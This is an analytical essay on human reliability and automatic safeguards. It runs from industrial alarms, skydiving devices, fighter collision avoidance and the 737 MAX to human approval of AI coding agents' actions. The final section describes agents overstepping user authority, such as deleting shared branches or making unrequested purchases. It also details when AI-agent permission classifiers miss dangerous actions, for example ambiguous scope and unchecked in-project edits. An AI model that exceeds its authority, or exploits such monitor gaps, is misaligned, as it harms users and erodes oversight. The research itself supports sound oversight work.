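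These errors did not always lead to bad decisions. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or better shutdown system, which Chambers and colleagues considered sensible given the uncertainty. Optimistic figures do more damage when a study concludes that the existing protection is enough, as the company that multiplied 0.001 by 0.001 had concluded.

Industry and regulators published detailed LOPA guidance in December 2009 in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Chambers and Pearson report that when officials then reviewed a new round of studies, some of the evidence had improved but many of the same problems remained. One study again multiplied two operators' error probabilities of 0.001 to get one in a million. The result would be about 50 in a million under THERP's low dependence and about 500 in a million under high dependence.

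HSE's specialists considered even the single error probability of 0.001 very low for an operator. Some analysts had used HEART but left out every condition that would raise the error rate. One engineer did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist on its team.

The 2009 guidance allows credit for a cross-check only if a written procedure requires it, the check is independent and effective, and the company keeps auditable records. It also warns that a second operator may add little or no protection beyond the first.

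### Comparing predictions with simulator crews

The largest tests of human reliability analysis (HRA) have used nuclear plant simulators. For *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, fourteen professional crews handled simulated emergencies at the Halden laboratory in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who did not know the results, used various methods to predict how often crews would fail at particular actions. The staff who scored the crews had no knowledge of these predictions.

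The emergencies were a leak in a steam generator, which transfers heat from the reactor's cooling water, and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Each had a simple and a complicated version. In the simple version of the leak, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in time. In the complicated version, in which some radiation readings failed, seven crews did not do so in time.

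Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest predictions for each action, the rest differed by up to a factor of 100 for the leak and by about a factor of 10 for the loss of water. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a company cannot assume that a particular method will give a safe upper limit.

The analysts tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at the hardest actions. One team estimated a 0.025 probability of failure for an action at which every crew failed. It had used a simplified form of THERP and assumed that crews would not need to diagnose anything further once they had started following the emergency procedures, but they had to keep working out what was happening. The same team included diagnosis when it analysed the loss of water, and identified many of the real difficulties.

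Counting successes and failures could also be misleading. In the complicated loss of water, two of three water-level gauges failed, so the displayed levels would never reach the point at which the procedure required crews to start emergency cooling. Ten crews provided usable data, and seven started it too late. Of the three that started in time, only one recognised that the gauges had failed. The other two started because their handling of the plant had raised the pressure, which triggered a different instruction.

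The analysts did better at identifying which actions were hard. Their combined predictions ranked the four hardest actions during the leak correctly, though many individual teams ranked the actions wrongly. The combined predictions showed no clear differences among the easier actions.

Fourteen crews are too few to test small probabilities. The NRC calculates that if none of them fails, the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.13. The experiment could therefore show that a prediction of 0.025 was too low for an action that every crew failed, but not whether 0.001 or 0.01 was right for an easy action. Many figures in risk studies are between 0.001 and 0.01.

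The international study also could not fully separate the effect of a method from that of the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison with crews at an American plant's simulator, but at least two teams used each method. This allowed the researchers to compare analysts who had followed the same instructions, as described in *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019). The teams' work diaries showed large differences in how much time they spent on the analysis, so some of the disagreement may depend on how thoroughly analysts study a task before they choose any numbers.

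### Whether the numbers are worth having

Supporters can defend these methods even if the estimates are inexact. An analyst who divides a response into steps can see which step contributes most to the risk, as in the SPAR-H example, where diagnosis mattered far more than action. Writing down the numbers also makes assumptions easier to spot. The British reviewers could object to 0.001 × 0.001 because they could see it in the company's analysis, but they could not have seen the same mistake in a statement that "operators check each other's work".

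However, the figures can look more certain than they are. One fuel company put the failure probability of its tank gauge at 0.017173, but expert teams in the Halden study differed by factors of 10 to 100 in their estimates of human error. Even with precise figures for equipment, the final estimate is imprecise if it also depends on a guess about the operator. Chambers also warns that engineers who concentrate on the estimate may not look for barriers that would prevent the error or limit its effects.

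A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions, reduces this problem, but only one of the 15 British studies included one. In the fuel-tank example, the company would miss its target whether the second operator failed on 3% of alarms or 30%, so it needs another safeguard either way. To avoid that expense, it would have to show that the operator fails on no more than one in 50 alarms, which would take about 150 realistic trials without a failure.

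## Automatic activation and the role left to the operator

In the fuel-tank example, the operator failed on one alarm in ten and the automatic shut-off on one demand in a hundred. Figures like these are the usual argument for automatic activation, in which a machine triggers the safeguard without waiting for a person. The full argument has three premises:

- people often fail to act, or act too late;
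- a machine can reliably detect the dangerous condition;
- a false activation costs less than a missed one.

How often each error happens matters as well as its cost. Suppose that replacing the person with a machine prevents M more disasters a year but causes F more needless activations. If L is the loss from a disaster and C the cost of activating the safeguard, the change is worthwhile when:

M × L > F × C

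A thousand needless activations for each disaster prevented may be acceptable if each one stops production for a few minutes, but not if an activation can itself kill people.

### Skydiving

Skydivers carry a main parachute, which they open by hand, and a reserve. Some open neither, or open one too low. In *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction*, Sitter (2018) lists distraction, trouble finding the handle and physical problems as common causes. A jumper still in freefall at 2,500 feet is about 13 seconds from the ground.

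*Risk Assessment, Decision Making and Their Impact on Safety in Sports Parachuting* describes an automatic activation device as a small computer in the parachute pack that senses altitude and rate of descent. If the jumper passes a set height, often about 750 feet, while still falling at close to freefall speed, the device cuts the loop that holds the reserve container closed, and the reserve opens. A jumper under an open main parachute normally descends much more slowly, so the device does nothing. At 750 feet, a jumper in freefall has about four seconds left before reaching the ground, so the device acts only after the jumper has had nearly all the available time to open a parachute.

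According to Sitter, 40% of American skydiving deaths from 1983 to 1987 happened because the jumper failed to open a parachute (a "no-pull") or opened it too late (a "low-pull"). The decade averaged 34 deaths a year, according to Parachutist's *Skydiving Fatalities Hit Historic Low*, so that is about 14 a year. By 2021, American skydiving had gone six years without a no-pull death and seven without a low-pull death, according to Crouch's *A Positive Direction*. However, Sitter lists one no-pull death in 2017, a suspected suicide by a jumper without an automatic activation device, which the US Parachute Association (USPA) may have reclassified. At least 90% of experienced jumpers now carry a device, according to USPA's *How Safe is Skydiving?*, and all student equipment includes one.

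Napier, Findley and Self (2020), in *Risk Homeostasis*, combined USPA's counts with sales and activation records for the Cypres, a popular device that came out in 1991. The table groups their yearly figures into two-year totals.

| Period | Cypres devices in the US at the end | Cypres saves | No-pull and low-pull deaths | Landing deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | 830 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 57 |
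| 1993–94 | 6,490 | 7 | 18 | 16 | 71 |
| 1995–96 | 14,190 | 29 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| 1997–98 | 21,700 | 32 | 2 | 29 | 77 |

Adding saves to no-pull and low-pull deaths gives the number of recorded occasions when a jumper fell dangerously low without an open parachute. There were 24 in 1991–92, 92% of them fatal, and 34 in 1997–98, 6% of them fatal. Because the number of occasions did not decrease, the device probably accounts for most of the decline in these deaths. The comparison somewhat overstates the device's effect, since some of the people it saved might have opened a parachute in the last few seconds, and nobody recorded such narrow escapes before the device existed.

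USPA also credits other changes. Sitter mentions better training and more dependable parachutes, and Crouch mentions that jumpers now open their main parachutes at higher altitudes. Parachutist's *A Widespread Improvement* (2024) adds the reserve static line, a strap that opens the reserve as soon as the jumper releases a faulty main.

Total deaths did not fall in the 1990s, because landing deaths rose. Napier and colleagues explain this by risk homeostasis, the theory that people who feel safer take more risks until the danger feels the same as before. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.45 between yearly saves and landing deaths. With only eight years of data, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and any two quantities that rise over time tend to correlate. Parachutist gives a simpler explanation, which is that new fabrics and designs in the early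 1990s let people fly much smaller and faster parachutes, and training lagged behind. The device could not prevent these deaths because they happened under a working parachute.

Jumpers also have to switch the device on and deal with some malfunctions themselves. Skydivers have died with devices they had not switched on. Once a main parachute opens, the device disarms itself, so a jumper who releases a faulty main at low altitude may not fall fast enough to rearm it before reaching the ground. Malfunctions of the main parachute caused 11 of the 24 American skydiving deaths in 2017, and most of these jumpers had to recognise the problem and act on it themselves.

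A higher activation height gives the reserve more time to inflate but causes more false activations, in which the device fires while the main parachute is just opening. Crouch's *A Record Low* reports that USPA found at least nine cases in which a device fired but the jumper hit the ground under a partly inflated reserve. The Canadian skydiving association's *AIM Analysis* (CSPA, 2026) describes a jumper who opened a slow main late, then had two parachutes out at once, released the main and landed safely. Because of this trade-off, USPA raised the minimum height for opening the main from 2,000 to 2,500 feet, and manufacturers let jumpers choose a higher activation height.

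False activations do happen. The *2024 ISC Safety Survey Report* (McNulty, 2025), an international survey, reports 58 saves in 2024 and 27 deaths from all causes. Of one country's 12 activations, three saved lives, four happened in descending aircraft and five while the jumper was already carrying out emergency procedures. Even if the other nine were useless, the devices were worth having there as long as the average harm from a needless activation was less than a third as bad as a death. The harm is usually far smaller, although a reserve that opens near an aircraft's door can pull the jumper out.

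Cirrus pilots, who have to trigger their parachute by hand, used it in only about 27% of the emergencies in the 2012 review.

### Fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

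Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and motion with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. When that path would only just clear the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls the nose up hard and then returns control to the pilot. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, one design requirement is that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen.

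An automatic system can detect a fatal dive more easily if it waits. Ten seconds before impact, the dive can look the same as an ordinary attack on a ground target, but in the last second or two, hardly any pilot in control would still be diving. In signal detection terms, the two kinds of dive overlap less by then, so the system can have few misses and few false alarms.

A warning would have to come earlier, because the pilot needs time to react. If an aircraft is losing 400 feet a second and the pilot needs five seconds to notice the warning, understand it and pull up, the warning must sound 2,000 feet above the height at which the automatic recovery begins. It would then interrupt many normal dives, and pilots might ignore it or switch it off.

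Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. If so, it could prevent about 74% of F-16 pilot deaths. The counts of saves do not test that estimate, because they omit crashes that happened despite the system. They also omit needless activations. But at least one save is hard to dispute. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes an F-16 trainee who passed out, when no warning or manual control would have helped, and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

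### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX airliner with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading activated MCAS, which pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

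The crews could stop MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to respond within about four seconds. But the Lion Air pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, and the false reading also set off other warnings that the crew had to interpret. A different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. They used the switches and completed the flight with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They seem to have restored power to the motor, and MCAS activated again.

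Unlike skydiving devices and Auto GCAS, MCAS could not reliably detect the dangerous condition, and its false activations were as deadly as the danger itself. Near-stalls are also very rare in airline flying, so even with a fairly reliable sensor, a large share of activations would be false. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also activates only once per event, and weakly enough that pilots can counter it with the control column.

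Requiring sensors to agree reduces false activations but can increase misses. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm when there is no danger, and the same chance of missing a real danger.

| Rule for activation | Chance of a false activation | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| At least two of three sensors | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

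These figures are valid only if the sensors fail independently. Ice can block several at once, as it did on an Air France Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The MAX crews had to work out what had gone wrong and take over at the worst moment, a job that automation often leaves to people. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which tend to be the rarest and hardest.

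Automation also takes away the practice that operators need for those tasks. Bainbridge distinguished several things they lose:

- **Manual skill.** An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced again.
- **Knowledge of the process.** People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.
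- **Awareness of the current situation.** Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over has no such time.

An emergency demands more skill than usual because the process is already behaving abnormally. The first operators of automated systems could rely on skills they had learned before automation, but Bainbridge feared that later generations would never have learned them.

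Monitoring is no easier, because people are bad at watching for very rare events. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody must notice when the alarms fail. A computer may also make decisions too quickly, and from too much information, for any person to check. If the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

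Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. For slower failures, operators could practise in simulators or control the process by hand for a short time each shift. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they get the least experience of handling problems.

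### Later evidence and replies

Many accidents since 1983 fit this account. Strauch's 2017 article *Ironies of Automation*, which reuses Bainbridge's title, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine on its way to San Francisco. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep dive, and the pilots recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

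Strauch also describes a cruise ship whose officers had entered unsuitable settings into its automatic steering. A junior officer took over without knowing about the settings and was alarmed by the ship's turns. He switched to manual steering and made the turns worse, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had warned that an unpractised operator could cause this kind of growing oscillation.

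Accident reports cannot show whether automation makes a system more dangerous overall, because investigators study flights on which the pilots' takeover from automation failed, and seldom those on which it succeeded or on which automation prevented the emergency. Experimental results are mixed. Strauch cites a study in which people detected faults better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. But Bainbridge herself cites research in which manual control gave better results for a simple task, while an autopilot did better in the busy cockpit of a flight simulator.

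Her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour is also too strong, because Teichner found only small losses for stationary signals.

Another reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), questions the belief that human variability is mainly a source of error, arguing that few common safety solutions would work without it. The MAX offers some support, since the crew on the evening before the Lion Air crash saved their flight by improvising. But the next crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft and crashed. A safeguard that needs people to improvise within seconds will have a high probability of failure on demand, even if some of them succeed.

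Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to automation that takes over routine work. A skydiver with an activation device still opens the main parachute by hand on every jump, and a fighter pilot with Auto GCAS still flies the aircraft. These systems act only when the person does not, so they take away almost no practice. Skills that are rarely needed, such as using the reserve parachute, still fade. USPA members used their reserve about once in 726 jumps in 2025, so someone who jumps 100 times a year would need it about once in seven years.

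Automation can also hide an operator's existing lack of skill. Strauch describes an airline captain who had failed two flight examinations before passing them and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control speed. On a snowy night in 1994, with nothing visible outside, the captain let the aircraft get too slow, and it crashed near Columbus, Ohio. His earlier flights had given little sign of the problem.

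### Four ways to divide the work

Designers can combine a person and a machine in four main ways. The table compares them using invented error rates. The operator fails to act in 20% of dangerous events, and the machine misses 2%. An operator with a veto cancels 5% of needed activations and 80% of false ones.

| Arrangement | Example | Missed per 1,000 dangerous events | False activations that go ahead, per 100 started by the machine |
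|---|---|---|---|
| Person triggers | Cirrus parachute | 200 | None |
| Machine triggers, person may veto | MCAS and its cut-off switches | 69 | 20 |
| Machine triggers alone | Sprinkler | 20 | 100 |
| Machine triggers if the person does not respond | Skydiving device | 4 | 100 |

The table leaves out needless activations by people. The result for the last arrangement assumes that the person and the machine fail independently, and that the safeguard still works when it starts late. If one faulty gauge gives both a wrong reading, they will fail together.

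Leaving activation to a person makes sense when activating the mechanism is costly or irreversible, the decision depends on things no sensor can measure, and there is enough time to decide. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown practical if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A Cirrus pilot has to weigh the terrain, the height and the chance of restarting the engine, a judgment that would be difficult to automate, but often has less than two minutes to make it.

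A veto is useful if people can recognise a false activation quickly and stop it before it does harm. Auto GCAS has an override, according to Defence Blog, and a needless pull-up is over in seconds. The MAX crews had a veto too, but they had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault before they could use it, while each activation made the aircraft harder to control. People can also veto a correct activation. For example, a disoriented pilot who feels certain the aircraft is level may cancel the recovery that would have saved it. In the table, wrong vetoes cause 49 of the 69 misses.

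Fully automatic activation suits dangers that develop faster than anyone can respond and safeguards that do little damage when they activate needlessly. Bainbridge's example is a nuclear reactor that can fail within seconds. She concluded that nobody should build such a plant if the consequences of failure are unacceptable and nobody can build a reliable automatic response. Full automation can also suit minor, frequent decisions that would wear a person out, which is one reason some developers replace approval prompts with AI classifiers.

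The machine works best as a backup when people usually act correctly but may be distracted or unconscious, and when it can detect that they have not acted. It must also wait long enough to give the person a real chance to act, yet activate early enough to work. People may come to rely on the backup, which Sitter warns skydivers against. In the example, if reliance raised the operator's failure rate from 20% to 50%, misses would rise from 4 to 10 per 1,000. They would reach 20, the number with the machine alone, only if the operator never acted.

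An automatic backup prevents false activations only if the operator can signal that nothing is wrong. On the Deepwater Millennium, the two-minute delay before the general alarm reportedly gave the crew a chance to do this. Such a delay works only where people can safely wait two minutes for the alarm.

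## People approving the actions of AI agents

An approval prompt blocks an AI agent's action until a person allows it, whereas the delayed alarm on the Deepwater Millennium sounded if nobody responded. The prompt gives little protection if the person allows nearly everything.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which software developers instruct in ordinary language. These agents can write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. An agent told to fix a bug may read dozens of files, edit a few, install a missing component, run the tests and upload the result to the team's shared code repository. It usually has much of the developer's access, so a wrong command can delete data or publish a password.

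### What the user has to judge

A typical approval prompt shows the command the agent is about to run or the file it is about to change. The user can allow the action once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. To decide well, the user needs to know what the action will do on this particular computer, whether it falls within the task they gave, and whether they could undo it.

The text of a command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in that project defines "clean" that way. The approval prompt would look the same in both projects, so a user would have to open that file to know what the command would delete.

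Even a user who understands an agent's command may find it hard to tell whether it exceeds their request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in April 2026, and notes that one programming task can trigger dozens of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they respond to these prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain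 extra privileges, but a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

### The August 2026 experiment

Those answers describe what people believe they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured what they actually do. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The method resembles airports' practice of inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images.

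Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a second AI model) reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

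| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers tended to miss the same commands that the classifier missed. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but 6 (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. A likely explanation is that some dangerous commands resemble harmless ones, so both people and classifiers miss them.

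A human check on top of the classifier would therefore have added very little. Blocking every command that either the human or the classifier objected to would have stopped 943 instead of 937, lowering the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the two checks had been independent, the miss rate would have fallen to 9.5%. In the THERP formula, this difference corresponds to a dependence of about 60% between the checks, which is above the "high" level, although an estimate based on six commands is rough.

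Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, as in the research on long watches. But testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so part of the decline may come from a change in who was still being tested.

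The rate for working developers could be well above or below 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer might look harder at a command that touches their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target.

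Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so it had a financial interest in the result. It also published no false alarm rate for the experiment. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without evidence that the classifier lets harmless commands through. Anthropic had published such evidence in March, but for an earlier version of the classifier.

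In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Even if developers in their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%, compared with 89% for the classifier.

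### An independent experiment with other users

People did better in an experiment that Anthropic was not involved in. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions of about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

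Participants who had to approve every action saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. Seven of these actions were ones the user had not asked for, and participants refused 60% of them. Research on rare targets suggests that the detection rate would be higher here than for one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. But the harms were also milder than those of such a command, and approval was not always an error. Nearly nine in ten participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea.

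A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven that went too far. This cut the number of prompts by almost half but did not by itself make people more careful, and they refused only 54% of those seven actions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect because this group saw only the actions for which it had chosen "ask". Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection the prompts give.

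### Comparison with an operator answering an alarm

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, whereas the chemical industry customarily assumes that a trained operator fails on 10% of alarms. The figures are not directly comparable, because only the 86% was measured and the tasks differ in ways that favour the operator.

An alarm in a plant sounds because an instrument has detected something abnormal. The operator's response has usually been decided in advance, and the operator may have practised it. An approval prompt appears before every action of a given kind, whether or not anything is wrong, so the user has to detect the danger as well as respond to it. The equivalent in a plant would be an operator having to approve every valve movement the control system made and spot the one that would cause a spill.

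Approval requests also differ from alarms in which response is easiest. Operators who hear an alarm know they are expected to act, while a user with a half-finished program is expected to approve the agent's action, and refusing delays the user's own work.

A rough calculation suggests that more caution alone would not solve the problem. Anthropic reports that real users refuse about 3% of prompts. If nearly all of those prompts are harmless, the false alarm rate is also about 3%. Combined with the testers' miss rate of 86%, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. At that sensitivity, people would have to refuse two-thirds of harmless actions to catch 89% of dangerous ones. The calculation mixes two groups of people, and users refuse actions for many reasons besides danger. Still, it suggests that users need better information about what a command will do more than they need reminders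 to be careful.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but careful reviewers would also approve most prompts if few actions were dangerous. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, more than users actually do. The approval rate therefore cannot show whether people are careful. The experiment is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

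When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic considers this evidence that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, since a plan is written in ordinary language and comes once per task. But users may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the rejection rates for plans and commands do not measure the same kind of judgement.

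Another possibility is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

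People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. Interrupting works best against problems that develop slowly, since a single command can delete a database before anyone reacts. Prior approval matters most for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its programming interface, but Claude itself made the classifications.

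Many developers who carefully review the code that agents write still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not significant. Reviewing the finished code does not make up for this, because a command that deletes files or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

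It can be reasonable not to read every prompt. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per decision when they had to approve everything. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user at that pace spends about 2.2 hours on prompts for each dangerous action. At the testers' detection rate, the user spends 16 hours for each dangerous action caught. Two days of work is worthwhile to save a company's customer database, but not a temporary file.

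### Switching the prompts off

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, according to Anthropic, and 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer directly.

By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any code in a particular programming language to run, which in practice allows almost any action. Such a rule stays in force after the task it was written for, just as the German operators left machine guards bypassed after a special job was over.

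Bypass and inattention each reduce the share of dangerous commands that prompts stop, and their effects compound. If users in the other three-quarters of sessions caught such commands at the same rate as the testers, and the commands were equally common in all sessions, prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of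 the seven types of action. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

### How well the classifier works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 mainly as a substitute for running without any checks. Actions that only read files and edits inside the project folder go ahead automatically. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands that the user has not specifically allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive argument cannot affect its decision.

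The classifier's quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage examines only those. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

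In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work might or might not cover deleting its history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode with 128 requests for computer-operations work in which the aim was clear but the target, scope or level of risk was not. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

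One reason was that 37% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier did not check. Anthropic allows these edits because developers can normally review and reverse them, but an edit can do the same damage as a forbidden command. The classifier also did no better than chance on the 160 actions it did check, blocking about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the harmless ones.

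Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict the 17%, because the two tests used very different work. Their test also predates the version in the August experiment. In between, Anthropic had the British AI safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier and then strengthened it, partly by supplying more information about the projects it protects. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The figures from the various tests are as follows:

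| Test of the classifier | Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases from employees' sessions, March (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of a separate 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to send data outside, March (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous operations work, April (Ji and colleagues) | 253 | 81% | 32% of those it reviewed |
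| Apollo's attacks, after strengthening (Anthropic) | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |
| Commands from the tester experiment, August (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |

A company deciding whether to rely on auto mode therefore needs to know which of these tests its work resembles. Auto mode works better when instructions are clear and dangerous commands are obvious than when instructions about shared systems are vague, and people often give vague instructions.

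Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance and is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

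Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is weaker than the experimental evidence. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have chosen manual approval more often, which would make it look worse than it is.

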